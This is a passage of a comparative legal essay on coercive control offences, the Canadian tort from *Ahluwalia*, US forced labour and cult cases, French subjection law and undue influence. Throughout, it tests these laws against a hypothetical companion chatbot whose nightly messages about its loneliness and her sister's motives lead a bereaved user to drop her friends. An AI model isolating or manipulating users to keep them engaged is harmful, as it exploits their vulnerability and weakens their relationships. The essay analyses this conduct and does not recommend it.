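Controlling behaviour is common in ordinary relationships. One partner may insist on a budget, object to an old boyfriend or ask for a text on the way home. The CPS uses a distinction from police guidance to separate this behaviour from abuse. In many couples one person sometimes decides and the other compromises, but in an abusive relationship the decisions become rules, and breaking them has consequences. The distinction is helpful guidance, but it is not an element of the offence. A prosecutor need not prove that breaking a rule had consequences, because fear of them can be just as powerful.

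The Canadian Department of Justice responds to concerns about over-reach by pointing to the mental element and the requirement of a threat to safety. It says the offence would not cover isolated incidents, or controlling conduct that does not form a pattern threatening the partner's safety. But the list of conduct is open-ended and there is no special defence, so someone who takes over the bank account of a partner with a gambling addiction would have to argue that this did not threaten anyone's safety. In England, the best-interests defence fits that situation directly.

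Other critics think the offences are too narrow. In *Canada is moving too slowly on coercive control in elder abuse cases*, Campbell Pope and Khan (2026) welcome the recognition of coercive control, including by Canada's Supreme Court in *Ahluwalia v Ahluwalia*. But they object that a law about intimate partners leaves out elder abuse. An adult son who controls his mother's money and visitors could commit the English offence but not the Canadian one.

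A more troubling objection is that abusers will use the offence against their victims. In *Recommended amendments regarding Bill C-16*, a brief for Canada's National Association of Women and the Law, Zaccour (2026) warns that abusers are skilled at presenting themselves as the injured party. She objects particularly to a paragraph about controlling how a partner cares for children. She argues that family courts already accuse mothers of manipulation for trying to protect their children from a violent father, and that he could now threaten them with prosecution too. She also wants the offence to require conduct that is both coercive and controlling, because people too easily see women as controlling.

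Narcity's *Coercive control law will help survivors, MPs told* reports a fear about cross-complaints, in which each partner accuses the other. The lawyer Karine Barrette told the same committee that police and prosecutors needed proper training. Evidence from England gives some support to both views. Barlow and Walklate found that police sometimes misidentified the main abuser, particularly when both partners had been drinking, and that many problems remained after years of training.

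Zaccour (2026) repeated her request about childcare in a second brief with the same title, submitted to the Senate in June. The Senate committee made no amendments (Parliament of Canada, *C-16*, 2026), so the paragraph stayed in the bill.

Zaccour also objects to the reasonable person test itself. She argues that if an abuser uses spiders to frighten a partner he knows is terrified of them, it shouldn't matter that another woman would have laughed. She accepts that a conduct test helps the "resilient victim" who was never afraid, and proposes that either actual fear or a reasonable expectation of it should be enough. A judge could reach the same result under the existing wording by counting the phobia among the circumstances, since Canadian courts must consider whether the accused targeted a vulnerability. But Zaccour wanted to delete that reference to manipulation, because she thinks the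 imbalance of power matters, rather than whether the abuser's tactics matched the victim's particular weakness.

Under section 76, evidence of fear or distress will usually have to come from the victim, which is a practical problem as well as a legal one because she may still love the defendant, live with him or depend on his income. Canada has just removed a similar requirement to prove fear from its criminal harassment offence, partly because proving it often meant calling the victim to testify. Under the suggested direction in New South Wales, jurors need no evidence from the victim about how the behaviour affected her.

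A conduct test removes only part of the victim's burden, because she is often the only witness to what happened at home. The CPS tells prosecutors to consider from the outset whether they could proceed without her, using phone records, bank statements, doorbell footage and the testimony of people who noticed a change. Collecting such evidence can also burden her, since police may keep her phone for long periods. Women told Barlow and Walklate that they were frustrated by delays and by hearing so little about their cases, and one said she had given up.

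Many victims don't want a prosecution. Barlow and Walklate cite earlier research finding that people who call the police about domestic abuse usually want the abuse to stop. A low charge rate is not necessarily a failure for these victims if they get help in some other way.

### The bereaved woman and a human partner

None of the five offences covers the companion chatbot, because each requires a relationship between two people. English law leaves "intimate personal relationship" undefined, and the CPS accepts that emotional closeness without sex can be enough. But a chatbot is not a person who can commit a crime, and the company behind it, though a legal person, is not the user's partner.

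Suppose that a new boyfriend, instead of a chatbot, sends the bereaved woman the same nightly messages about his loneliness and her sister's motives, and that she again drops her friends and says she is happy.

He has committed no offence in England or Ireland, because she is neither frightened nor distressed. Prosecutors in Scotland could point to isolation and dependence, which are both on the list, but they would also have to persuade a jury that his messages were likely to cause her fear, alarm, distress or some other harm. In New South Wales they would need to prove that he meant to control her rather than keep her company. In Canada they would struggle to show that a reasonable partner would feel unsafe because he said he was lonely. That would change if he had threatened to kill himself whenever she tried to leave, because the Canadian offence expressly lists such threats.

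Prosecutors could at least present all hundred or so nights together, and the jury could consider what he knew about her bereavement. The weakness of the case is that he never imposed a rule or threatened a consequence. She could have phoned her friends at any time, and the dispute is about why she didn't.

In the illness variant, her depression could satisfy the English test if it came with serious distress and disrupted her daily life. Prosecutors would still have to show that his behaviour was controlling or coercive, that it caused the distress and that he ought to have foreseen it. If she ignored his messages, the English and Irish charges would again fail. The other three offences do not depend on her reaction, so the case under them would be about as weak as when she dropped her friends.

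The English offence does cover the woman's sister, because relatives count as personally connected. If the sister repeatedly took away the woman's phone and checked her messages to keep her off the app, and this caused the woman distress serious enough to disrupt her life, the sister could be prosecuted. The sister would have to rely on the defence that she reasonably believed she was acting in the woman's best interests.

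## Loss of autonomy as the harm

Most of the tests discussed so far do not cover the woman in the basic case, because she is not suffering. A few laws instead treat the loss of autonomy as the injury. Canadian judges have done this in civil claims by abused partners, American legislators in defining the crime of forced labour, and French legislators in creating offences first aimed at cults. Each law still needs a way to distinguish losing control of one's life from changing one's mind.

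### *Ahluwalia v. Ahluwalia*

Kuldeep and Amrit Ahluwalia married in 1999 and separated in 2016. Amrit asked an Ontario court to divide their property, and Kuldeep later claimed damages for years of violence, emotional abuse and financial control. *Landmark Supreme Court of Canada decision creates new tort* (Mach, 2026) reports that the trial judge created a tort of "family violence" in 2022 and awarded her $150,000. A year later Ontario's Court of Appeal held that existing torts were enough and reduced the award to $100,000.

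Neither side appealed the amount, so the Supreme Court of Canada only had to decide which wrong he had committed. On 15 May 2026, six of the nine judges recognised a new tort of intimate partner violence. Justice Nicholas Kasirer, writing for five of them, gave it three elements:

- the abusive conduct happened during an intimate partnership or its aftermath;
- the defendant engaged in that conduct intentionally;
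- the conduct, judged objectively, amounted to coercive control.

An intimate partnership need not involve marriage, sex or a shared home. The second element is easy to meet, because the defendant must have intended his act, such as taking his wife's bank card, but need not have intended to control her. The offence in New South Wales, by contrast, requires an intention to coerce or control.

The third element is the most important. UBC Wiki's *Intimate partner violence* quotes the judges' summary of it. The trial judge must ask whether a reasonable person who knew the full context of the relationship would see the defendant's acts, taken together, as an assertion of control that deprives the plaintiff of dignity, autonomy and equality. The key feature is "the breakdown of the plaintiff's will", seen in her reduced power to decide important matters in her own life or to take part in the couple's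 decisions. Kasirer's examples include isolation, surveillance, financial control, abuse of litigation and threats of suicide.

A plaintiff who proves the three elements does not have to prove any other harm. The court treats the injury to her dignity as following from the wrong itself, so she does not need a diagnosis or evidence of distress, although either can increase her damages. The law has long treated battery similarly, since an unwanted touch is a wrong even if it causes no physical injury.

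### The disagreement over existing claims

Under the majority's approach, a court can create a tort only if someone has violated a recognised legal interest and existing remedies are inadequate, and it must make the new tort no wider than the gap those remedies leave. Kasirer argued that none of the existing torts captured what Mr Ahluwalia had done. Battery protects the body. Assault requires fear of imminent contact, while a controlled partner may live with a general fear of what will happen if she disobeys. In Canada, intentional infliction of emotional distress requires flagrant conduct and a provable illness, but control often consists of minor acts and may not make the victim ill.

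Justice Andromache Karakatsanis agreed that a new tort was necessary but thought this one too narrow. According to Mondaq, she would have extended it to any act or threat of violence between partners that caused physical or psychological harm. A victim could then bring the whole history in one claim without showing that each part was about control.

Justice Mahmud Jamal and two colleagues dissented. As Torys' *A supreme recipe for new torts* (2026) explains, Jamal thought that courts should create a tort only when existing ones, flexibly applied, cannot compensate the plaintiff in front of them, and that anything more was "abstract law reform". He also doubted that the majority's social science was strong enough to support new law. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ahluwalia v. Ahluwalia* (2026), a summary by court staff, reports two facts that supported his argument about existing torts. The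 trial judge had said she would have awarded the same sum for assault and intentional infliction of emotional distress, and Mr Ahluwalia had conceded on appeal that he was liable under existing torts.

The dissent looks right about Ms Ahluwalia herself, since she would have received $100,000 with or without the new tort the majority created. The majority's argument is much stronger for someone like the wife whose husband took her wages and cut her off from her friends without ever hitting or threatening her. She has no claim for battery or assault, and none for emotional distress if she never became ill.

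The first reported award under the new tort separated the two kinds of harm. In *Mitchell v. Mitchell*, a husband had beaten, threatened and isolated his wife during a 54-year marriage. Cozen O'Connor's *Mitchell v. Mitchell* (2026) explains that the Ontario judge set damages under the older torts at $300,000, then added $100,000 for lost autonomy, dignity and equality, and $25,000 in punitive damages. It is hard to say why the extra sum should be $100,000 and not half or twice as much. The dissenters had complained that the majority gave too little guidance on this question.

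A few days later, in *Fang v. Lu*, another Ontario judge awarded $40,000 for 16 months of abuse. Lerners' *Beyond Ahluwalia* (2026) suggests that the award may have been smaller partly because the wife had called no medical or expert witness.

Winning may not help many victims. Godden-Rasul (2026), in *Ahluwalia v. Ahluwalia*, points out that most abusers have no insurance for such claims and cannot pay, and that litigation is slow and expensive. She also expects some abusers to bring counter-claims. Kasirer told judges not to mistake a victim's resistance for coercive control, but a man whose wife hit back could still sue her for battery.

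### Judging a broken will

Loss of control is in one respect easier to prove than distress, because other people can see much of it. Relatives may notice who holds the money, who answers the phone and who needs permission to go out, and bank records and messages may confirm their accounts. All four of the Mitchells' children supported their mother's account, and the judge also relied on recordings of the husband. In Maryland, William Harris lost his case over mockery of his stutter because he could not show how much worse he felt. If the court had asked what his supervisor had stopped him from doing, it could have considered the refused transfer, although a supervisor is not an intimate partner.

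Outward facts often do not explain why someone complied. Mrs Mitchell had access to the family's money, but the judge still found financial abuse because she feared that spending without approval would provoke accusations, anger or retaliation. Another wife with the same access might let her husband manage the money because she finds it boring. The court therefore still has to consider what the plaintiff feared, but it can check that fear against how the defendant behaved when she last said no. No similar check exists for how miserable someone felt on a particular evening.

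The judges tried to keep ordinary unhappiness out of the new tort. According to *The Supreme Court of Canada Recognizes a New Tort* (Steen and Rajput, 2026), an imbalance between partners isn't enough by itself, and neither are dishonesty, infidelity, emotional neglect or disagreements. Mary-Jo Maur, a law professor whose work the court cited, praised its account of coercive control but said in National Magazine's *Supreme Court recognizes new tort of intimate partner violence* that the issue would be how trial judges define it. *Mitchell* and *Fang* were much easier cases than one about guilt and flattery would be, because both husbands had been violent. Separation.ca's *Mitchell v. Mitchell, 2026 ONSC 4259* notes that Mr Mitchell had also used his large gun collection to intimidate his wife.

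"Breakdown of the will" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a loss of agency or a loss of authenticity. A woman who hands over her wages out of fear loses agency. Her will still works, and she uses it to avoid something worse, but she lacks the power to decide otherwise. Kasirer's explanation of the phrase describes her well, but it fits badly when someone has changed what the other person wants. If a man gradually persuades his partner that her friends despise her, she may drop them by her own decision and feel relieved. She keeps the power to decide but loses authenticity, because he has chosen what she decides. Courts have far more practice with losses of agency.

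### Harm serious enough to keep someone working

American forced labour law measures pressure by what it would make a person do. The law grew out of a failed prosecution, *United States v. Kozminski* (1988). Two men with intellectual disabilities had worked on a Michigan dairy farm seven days a week, often for 17 hours a day and eventually without pay. Prosecutors argued that the owners had held them in involuntary servitude partly by psychological means, such as isolating them until they believed they had no alternative. The US Supreme Court held that the offence required physical or legal coercion, or threats of it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor worried that a psychological test would depend on the victim's state of mind and give no fair notice of what was criminal. Such a test might cover a parent who kept an adult child in the family business by threatening to withdraw affection, or a religious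 leader whose followers worked for nothing.

Congress responded in 2000 by creating a new crime, now section 1589 of title 18 of the US Code. A person commits it by knowingly obtaining someone's labour or services through force, serious harm, abuse of the legal process, or threats of any of these. A scheme intended to make the worker believe that refusing to work would lead to serious harm is also enough. Since 2008 the section has defined serious harm to include psychological, financial and reputational harm. The harm must be serious enough, in all the circumstances, to "compel a reasonable person of the same background and in the same circumstances" to keep working in order to avoid it.

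Suppose an employer tells a live-in housekeeper that if she leaves, he will tell her family abroad that she has been working as a prostitute. The jury has to ask whether that threat would make a reasonable woman from her community, with the same money and immigration status, stay in the job. It does not need to decide how distressed she was or whether she had an illness. The threat may be enough even if a lawyer from Boston would ignore it. This test is more precise than "serious distress" because the jury can compare the pressure with the work the person would otherwise refuse.

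The test also partly answers O'Connor's objection. The reasonable-person standard prevents a conviction based only on an unusual reaction, and the reference to background protects people whose circumstances make them easier to threaten. But the definition covers only work that someone does *to avoid harm*. It excludes a volunteer who works 80 hours a week because she believes in the cause, no matter how she came to believe in it.

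Prosecutors tested that boundary by charging Nicole Daedone and Rachel Cherwitz, the founder and former sales director of OneTaste, with conspiracy to commit forced labour. The California company sold courses in "orgasmic meditation". According to the Taipei Times (2025), prosecutors said the two women had groomed followers, many of them victims of sexual trauma, and used economic, sexual and psychological abuse, intimidation and indoctrination to make them perform sexual acts. A Brooklyn jury convicted both in June 2025 after a five-week trial. The conspiracy charge required an agreement to obtain labour by forbidden means, so the jurors did not have to find that the plan had worked on any particular follower.

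The defendants asked the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that the government had attacked their beliefs and confused the jurors about what conduct was criminal (Courthouse News, *Demanding verdict reversal, convicted sex cult leaders say feds violated First Amendment*, 2025). In August 2025, Salvatore's *OneTaste Execs Lose Acquittal Bid In Forced Labor Case* reported that the judge had refused to acquit them. In March 2026 she sentenced Daedone to nine years in prison and Cherwitz to six and a half. She also ordered Daedone to forfeit $12 million and awarded seven victims about $888,000 in restitution (The Washington Times, 2026).

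They have appealed. National Law Review's *When Persuasion Becomes a Crime* (2026), which takes their side, argues that the case is about whether a state may criminalise the persuasive power of ideas. This leaves out the alleged financial abuse and intimidation, which can be understood without a theory of mind control. Indoctrination is a harder part of the prosecution's account. If a group teaches that people who leave will lose their one chance of enlightenment, a sincere believer may keep working to avoid that loss. The teaching is then both a doctrine and the harm that keeps her there, and section 1589 has no rule for separating the two.

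### Coercive persuasion and religious groups

American courts had already debated for years whether religious groups could take away their members' freedom of choice. In coercive persuasion, captors use isolation, exhaustion, guilt and group pressure to change what a person believes. Psychologists developed the idea in studies of prisoners whom Chinese communists had held around the time of the Korean War. In the 1970s Margaret Singer, an American psychologist, and others applied it to new religious movements that did not lock anyone up.

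In January 1979 two young men approached David Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate, at a bus stop in San Francisco. They invited him to dinner at what they called a community of socially concerned people, and when he asked if it had a religious connection, they said no. They belonged to the Unification Church, founded in Korea by Sun Myung Moon. Molko went on to the group's rural camps, where members filled the days with lectures, exercise and discussion and seldom left him alone. He learned the group's identity only later, and then he joined and gave the church $6,000. Deprogrammers hired by his parents seized him as he left the California bar exam, and after three days with them he gave up the church.

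Molko and another former member, Tracy Leal, sued for fraud and intentional infliction of emotional distress, among other claims. The church had a strong defense because both had known its identity before they became members. Singer and a psychiatrist were ready to testify that by then coercive persuasion had left Molko and Leal unable to make an independent decision. The lower courts ruled for the church without a trial.

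In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), six of the seven judges on the Supreme Court of California allowed the fraud claims to go to trial. They accepted that experts disagreed about brainwashing and left the dispute to a jury. The Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting* quotes Justice Stanley Mosk's distinction between religious belief, which the constitution fully protects, and conduct, which the state may restrict. A church could be liable for deceiving outsiders into undergoing coercive persuasion "without their knowledge or consent". People who know what they are entering can agree to intense pressure, as army recruits do, but Molko had no chance to agree because the church's recruiters had lied to him.

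The claim for emotional distress could also go ahead. According to Church Law & Tax's *Freedom of Religion*, however, the former members could not base it on threats of divine retribution for leaving, because the constitution protects such threats as religious speech. Anderson, the one partial dissenter, thought the majority had not gone far enough in protecting religion. He wrote in *Leal v. Holy Spirit Ass'n for Unification of World Christianity* that "systematic manipulation of social influences" was just another name for religious persuasion.

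Psychologists were divided too. The American Psychological Association had asked Singer to lead a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. In May 1987 one of the association's boards rejected the task force's report for lacking scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. The board said it did not have enough information to take a position on the subject. Earlier that year the association had joined a brief in *Molko* arguing that liability for coercive persuasion would violate religious freedom and undermine basic assumptions of the legal system, but it soon withdrew.

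Research on the same church gave reasons for doubt. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed about a thousand people who attended its residential workshops in the London area in 1979 and found that roughly nine in ten did not join. The workshops clearly did not overpower most attendees, but they could still have overpowered some of those who joined, for example by exploiting their loneliness.

*United States v. Fishman* (1990) did much more damage to the theory in court. Steven Fishman, charged with mail fraud, pleaded insanity and blamed the Church of Scientology's influence. He wanted Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe to testify about thought reform. A federal judge in California excluded this testimony under the test then in force, which required a theory to be generally accepted by scientists. The judge observed that the original research involved physical captivity and that scientists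 did not generally accept its extension to groups that used no force. He relied partly on the American Psychological Association's treatment of the task force report. Singer could still describe Fishman's mental condition, but not attribute it to thought reform.

*Fishman* was a ruling on evidence in one criminal trial, and in 1993 federal courts replaced the general acceptance test with a broader inquiry into reliability, but the scientific difficulty remains. An expert can describe lost sleep, constant company and pressure to confess, but so can an ordinary witness. To testify that a convert's decision was not her own, the expert needs a way to distinguish it from the decision of an equally enthusiastic convert who faced no such pressure. The claims in *Molko* also depended on that judgment, because the recruits had learned the truth before joining. A claim based only on the lie at the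 bus stop would not depend on it, but might be worth less.

### Psychological subjection in France

French legislators were less put off by these doubts. In 2000 the lower house of parliament approved an offence of "mental manipulation" aimed at cults. Churches and civil liberties groups objected, and the final law dropped the name but kept much of the wording. AP-HP's *Loi n° 2001-504 du 12 juin 2001* (2001) traces the law to a 1983 report for the prime minister and two later parliamentary inquiries.

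The 2001 law widened an existing offence of fraudulently abusing someone's ignorance or weakness. The widened offence protected minors, people vulnerable through age, illness or pregnancy, and people in a state of "psychological or physical subjection". That state had to result from serious or repeated pressure, or from techniques liable to impair judgment (*techniques propres à altérer le jugement*). The defendant had to have abused the person's ignorance or weakness to lead them to do, or not do, something seriously harmful to themselves. The offence did not require the involvement of a religious group.

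In 2004, French courts convicted the leader of Néo-Phare, a small apocalyptic group, after a follower killed himself. In the best-known case, which did not involve religion, Thierry Tilly persuaded eleven members of an aristocratic family, including a doctor, that they were the targets of a Masonic plot. Over about a decade, they shut themselves away and lost their château and some €4.5 million. In 2013, an appeal court sentenced Tilly to ten years in prison for this and related offences, including unlawful confinement. Education and age did not protect his victims, which suggests that the law was right not to require an obvious weakness.

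Under the 2001 wording, prosecutors had to prove that the defendant had exploited the subjection. The 2024 reform, *Loi n° 2024-420 du 10 mai 2024* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2024), moves subjection into its own article and makes it an offence to put or keep someone in that state. The means are unchanged. The result must be either a serious deterioration in the person's physical or mental health or conduct that seriously harms them. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Dérives sectaires* gives the basic penalty in the bill as three years in prison and a fine of €375,000.

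A speaker in a committee of the Assemblée nationale argued that the change would fill a gap, because the new offence rests on the victim's state and does not require fraudulent abuse. One example of that gap is a guru who ruins his followers' health without taking their money. The law committee of the Sénat, the upper house, was not convinced and deleted the offence from the bill, but the Assemblée restored it. The offence applies only to conduct since May 2024, so courts have had little time to interpret it.

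The phrase about techniques is the weakest part of the definition. The French verb *altérer* suggests damage as well as change, so an honest argument that changes someone's mind should not count. But a court can recognise damaged judgment only if it has some idea of what the person would have decided with sound judgment, and it may be tempted to infer the damage from a choice it finds bizarre. In 2002 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly invited France to reconsider the 2001 law. The other elements make the offence more workable. Prosecutors can rely on repeated pressure without identifying any special technique, and they must prove serious harm. In practice, a judge can start with the harm, such as a lost château or an abandoned cancer treatment, and then look for what caused it.

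### A convert who says she chose freely

Suppose a 26-year-old nurse goes to a free meditation class. The religious community that runs it does not identify itself for two weeks. Within a year she has moved in, handed over her savings and begun working 60 hours a week in its café without pay. She phones her parents at Christmas. The teachers say that people who leave lose their chance of salvation. When her parents ask the authorities to step in, she says she chose this life freely and has never been happier.

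The Canadian tort does not apply, because she and the community are not intimate partners. Even if it did, a civil claim needs a claimant, and she does not want to sue. A fraud claim under *Molko* has the same problem, although two weeks of concealment resemble what the recruiters did to him. If she left in five years and felt deceived, she might sue then, subject to time limits. A court would have to choose between what she says now, among believers, and what she would say later, among people who disapprove of them. Molko changed his account of the church after three days with deprogrammers, so his later view was not obviously freer from pressure than his earlier one.

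American prosecutors could act without her complaint, but if she works because she loves the community, nobody has compelled her by serious harm. They would have a better case if other members described debts, threats or punishments. Her contentment would not by itself defeat a conspiracy charge like the one against OneTaste's leaders, because the jury would be deciding what the leaders had agreed to do. Prosecutors who relied only on the teaching about salvation would face much the same objection that the court upheld in *Molko*.

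She is most likely to be overruled in France, where the offence has no exception for a person who agrees and a court could find that giving up her savings and wages seriously harmed her. She has some protection in practice because, according to AP-HP's *Loi n° 2024-420 du 10 mai 2024* (2024), the reform lets health professionals break confidentiality to report subjection, but generally only with the victim's agreement, which she would refuse.

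A novice in an enclosed convent also gives up property, wages and most contact with her family. The sociologist Thomas Robbins objected that talk of mind control ignores the rights of committed devotees, who insist that their choice is rational and who have freedoms of religion and association. A law that disregarded the nurse's account because of the life she had chosen would have to disregard the novice's too. How each woman joined is a better basis for distinguishing the two cases. The community hid its name and took the nurse's savings within a year, whereas the convent identified itself from the start, and Catholic orders make candidates wait several years before taking final vows. A court can establish those facts without deciding whether the nurse believes what she says.

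### The bereaved woman's lost friends

The Canadian tort, like the coercive control offences, doesn't cover the chatbot. It could cover the boyfriend who sends her the same nightly messages, since his intentional conduct is enough and her happiness is not a defence. But she would have to sue him, presumably after changing her mind about him, and prove that she had lost the power to decide important matters, even though he never imposed a rule on her. A judge might see a hundred nights of remarks about her sister as a pattern of isolation, or only as signs that he was needy and disliked her family.

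She provides no labour to the company, so the forced labour offence cannot apply. Its definition of serious harm could still be used to ask whether "I will be lonely" would compel a reasonable person, recently bereaved and talking to the app every night, to stay online. For one night it surely would not, because she can log off and feel only a moment's guilt. This test also doesn't cover the remarks about her sister, which change what she believes without pressuring her to do anything.

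Under *Molko*, she might have a different complaint, about what she knew when she agreed to be influenced. She knows that she is talking to an app and that a company sells it, but if the company designed the goodnight messages to keep her online and never told her, she did not knowingly agree to that. Her position is still weaker than Molko's, since he asked a direct question and was lied to.

The French offence comes closest. It requires neither a partner nor a religious group, French law allows companies to be prosecuted, and a hundred messages could count as repeated pressure. In the illness variant, her depression would count as a serious deterioration in mental health, but prosecutors would have to prove that the subjection caused it. In the basic case, they would have to show that dropping her friends had seriously harmed her, although she says it has not. In both cases they would also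 have to prove that she was in a state of subjection and that the company had acted deliberately, which would be difficult if it had only wanted her to renew her subscription. The woman who ignored the messages was never in that state, so the company committed no offence against her.

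## Undue influence

For more than 200 years, English judges have cancelled gifts and contracts that one person obtained by abusing influence over another. Undue influence is pressure or abuse of trust that makes a gift, contract or will not the person's own free decision. The victim need not have been ill, frightened or even unhappy. Judges can apply such a broad doctrine partly because it carries no prison sentence and they usually just undo the transaction.

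### Trust and the burden of proof

In 1871 a Miss Allcard joined the Sisters of the Poor, an Anglican order, and took vows of poverty and obedience. The order's rules required sisters to treat the superior's voice as the voice of God and not to seek outside advice without her permission. Allcard gave the superior, Miss Skinner, almost everything she owned. Allcard left the order in 1879 and sued six years later for what remained of the money.

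In *Allcard v. Skinner* (1887), the Court of Appeal found no sign that Skinner had pressured Allcard or kept the money for herself. The judges still thought Allcard could originally have taken her gifts back, because she had vowed obedience and could not freely seek advice, and so was not free to refuse. She lost only because two of the three judges thought she had waited too long to ask for them back.

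The House of Lords restated the doctrine in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which concerned eight wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls described two forms of undue influence. Actual undue influence involves open pressure, such as unlawful threats, and the claimant has to prove it. In the other form, usually called presumed undue influence, someone takes unfair advantage of a relationship, and a court can infer this without evidence of any particular act of persuasion:

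1. The claimant shows that she trusted the other person with her affairs, or that he had gained a dominant position over her.
2. She shows that the transaction calls for an explanation.
3. The burden then shifts to him to produce evidence that he did not abuse his influence.
4. He may try to do this by showing that she took independent advice.

The court presumes influence at the first step for some relationships, including parent and child, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient. Marriage is not one of them, because a wife may have ordinary reasons for giving her husband a large benefit.

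The second step limits the doctrine. Without it, Nicholls pointed out, a parent would have to justify every birthday present received from a child. The test comes from Lord Justice Lindley in *Allcard*, who thought a gift needed justifying if it was too large to be explained by friendship, charity or other "ordinary motives on which ordinary men act".

Shifting the burden of proof helps because influence usually happens in private, and the accused person knows the most about it. In an 1881 case that Nicholls described, a father short of money persuaded his inexperienced children to use their inheritance as security for his debts. Nobody could prove that he had pressed them, but he never came to court to explain himself, and the children won.

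Independent advice is a less reliable safeguard than it seems. As Nicholls observed, a person can fully understand a transaction and still act under someone else's influence. A solicitor can explain what a document means but may not be able to make a client feel free to refuse it.

Nicholls defined undue influence as getting someone's consent in a way that makes it unfair to treat the consent as an expression of free will, and he thought no more precise definition was possible. This is almost as circular as the definition of outrageous conduct. The four steps are more useful because a judge can apply them without first deciding what free will is.

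### Two American checklists

Donald Odorizzi taught at a California elementary school. In June 1964 police arrested him for homosexual activity, which was then a crime. He said he had just been released on bail and had not slept for 40 hours when the school superintendent and his principal came to his apartment. They told him they wanted to help him and there was no time to see a lawyer. They said they would fire him and publicise the case if he did not resign immediately. He signed a resignation. A month later a court dismissed the charges, and he tried to get his job back.

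In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), the California Court of Appeal held that the threat of dismissal was not duress, because the officials were legally entitled to start dismissal proceedings. But it allowed him to sue for undue influence, which it described as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". The court looked for a mismatch between one person's susceptibility and the other's pressure, so ordinary pressure on a very weak person can be enough. It listed seven signs of excessive pressure:

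- the discussion happens at an unusual or unsuitable time;
- the parties complete the deal in an unusual place;
- the persuader insists on finishing at once;
- the persuader heavily stresses the dangers of delay;
- several people work on one person;
- the weaker side has no outside adviser;
- the persuader says there is no time to consult a lawyer or financial adviser.

All seven fit Odorizzi's account. The court said "several" would usually be present but gave no number. It also said that regret alone does not let people undo a contract. A woman cannot return a dress just because a saleswoman charmed her into buying it, nor can a man return desert land he bought hoping it would become another Palm Springs. The school officials could have avoided the problem by calling Odorizzi to the office during working hours and giving him a night to think and consult a lawyer.

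California's legislature wrote a different checklist for probate and elder abuse cases, in force since 2014. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* (2025), undue influence is "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will "and results in inequity". A court must consider four factors:

- **Vulnerability.** Examples are illness, age, emotional distress, isolation and dependency. It also matters whether the influencer knew, or should have known, about the weakness.
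- **Apparent authority.** The influencer may be a relative, carer, lawyer or spiritual adviser, for example.
- **Tactics.** These include controlling someone's medication, sleep, information or contact with others, using affection or intimidation, and changing property rights hastily or secretly.
- **Fairness of the result.** The court can consider the cost to the victim, any departure from earlier intentions, and what the victim received in return.

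An unfair result alone does not establish undue influence. Quinn and Heisler (2019) explain in their training presentation, *Undue Influence*, that a judge need not find all four elements. But the definition requires inequity, so it is hard to see how a fair bargain could qualify.

Suppose a 79-year-old man comes home from hospital to the live-in carer who has looked after him for two years. Three days later, she tells him that another family has offered her more money and wants an answer by Friday. He offers her $60,000, half his savings, to stay, and she accepts. When his daughter finds out from a bank statement, he tells her the carer is worth it.

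| Checklist | Item | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| *Odorizzi* | Unsuitable time | Arguable: an ordinary breakfast, but he had just left hospital |
| | Unusual place | No: his own kitchen |
| | Insistence on finishing at once | Arguable: there was a deadline, but the other family set it |
| | Stress on the dangers of delay | Arguable: he would lose her, but she hardly dwelt on it |
| | Several persuaders | No |
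| | No outside adviser | Yes |
| | Claim that there is no time for advice | No |
| California | Vulnerability | Yes: age, illness and dependency, all known to her |
| | Apparent authority | Yes: she is his carer |
| | Tactics | Arguable: she controls his medication, but that is her job |
| | Unfair result | Arguable: it is half his savings, but she may have been badly underpaid |

The carer clearly shows one of the seven *Odorizzi* signs and meets two of the four California factors. The results differ because the signs describe a single high-pressure meeting, while the factors also cover a long relationship. A study for California's courts, written before the statutory definition, similarly distinguished a past transaction, such as a will, from ongoing influence.

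Neither list includes whether the other job offer was real, which might decide the case. The lists also don't weight their items, so two judges could agree on every row of the table and still disagree about the carer. An English judge would probably start by making her explain the payment, because a man had given half his savings to someone he depended on.

### Impaired consent or exploitation

Judges also disagree about why undue influence is wrong. Some emphasise the victim's impaired consent, which can exist even if the influencer meant well, while others emphasise the influencer's exploitation of the victim.

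The facts of the High Court of Australia's *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017) support either view. Mr Kennedy, a 67-year-old property developer with over $18 million, met Ms Thorne online. She was a 36-year-old from eastern Europe with no substantial assets. He told her early on that she would have to sign an agreement, because his money was for his children. She moved to Australia to marry him. About 11 days before the wedding, he took her to see solicitors about the agreement and said there would be no wedding unless she signed. An independent solicitor told her not to sign, and she understood the advice to be that the agreement was the worst the solicitor had ever seen. She signed four days before the wedding, believing she had no choice.

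All seven judges set the agreement aside for unconscionable conduct, a related doctrine that applies when someone takes advantage of another person's special disadvantage. Five also found undue influence, while the other two relied on unconscionable conduct alone, according to *Thorn in the Side of Prenuptial Agreements* (Barnett, 2017). One of the two, Justice Gordon, thought that Thorne had understood the agreement and had signed because she wanted the marriage to go ahead. The five judges in the majority could accept that she understood it and still find that she had not been free to refuse, since the solicitor's advice, though clear and correct, did not make her any freer to do so.

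A third view is that courts intervene to prevent abuse, whether or not any has happened. In *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, an Estates Gazette report of an English appeal, a woman defending a gift stressed that nobody had accused her of wrongdoing. She lost because, if ordinary motives could not explain a gift, public policy did not allow influence from a relationship of trust to harm the giver.

Bigwood (2026), in *Rescuing 'Fiduciary' Undue Influence Law in Australia*, argues that the choice between these views affects what each side must prove. If the presumption's purpose is prevention, the recipient has to prove that the giver's consent was free and informed, even when nobody can show that influence was used. If the presumption is only a way to infer what probably happened, the claimant still has to prove undue influence on the evidence as a whole. Bigwood thinks the majority in *Thorne*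 adopted the second approach, perhaps without meaning to abandon the first.

An appeal court in Canberra read *Thorne* more narrowly in *Wu v Wu* (2024). An 85-year-old man with poor English, who left financial decisions to his wife, had joined her in giving their home to one of their daughters. The court awarded him a half share, and it did not matter whether the daughter knew of her mother's influence. Bigwood points out that the court said it favoured prevention but also found undue influence, so either approach would have produced the same result.

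The choice would matter more for a company whose chatbot makes users dependent without anyone planning it. The company could answer a charge of exploitation by showing it meant no harm, but that would not be a defense if the question were whether the user consented freely.

### Pressure in will-making

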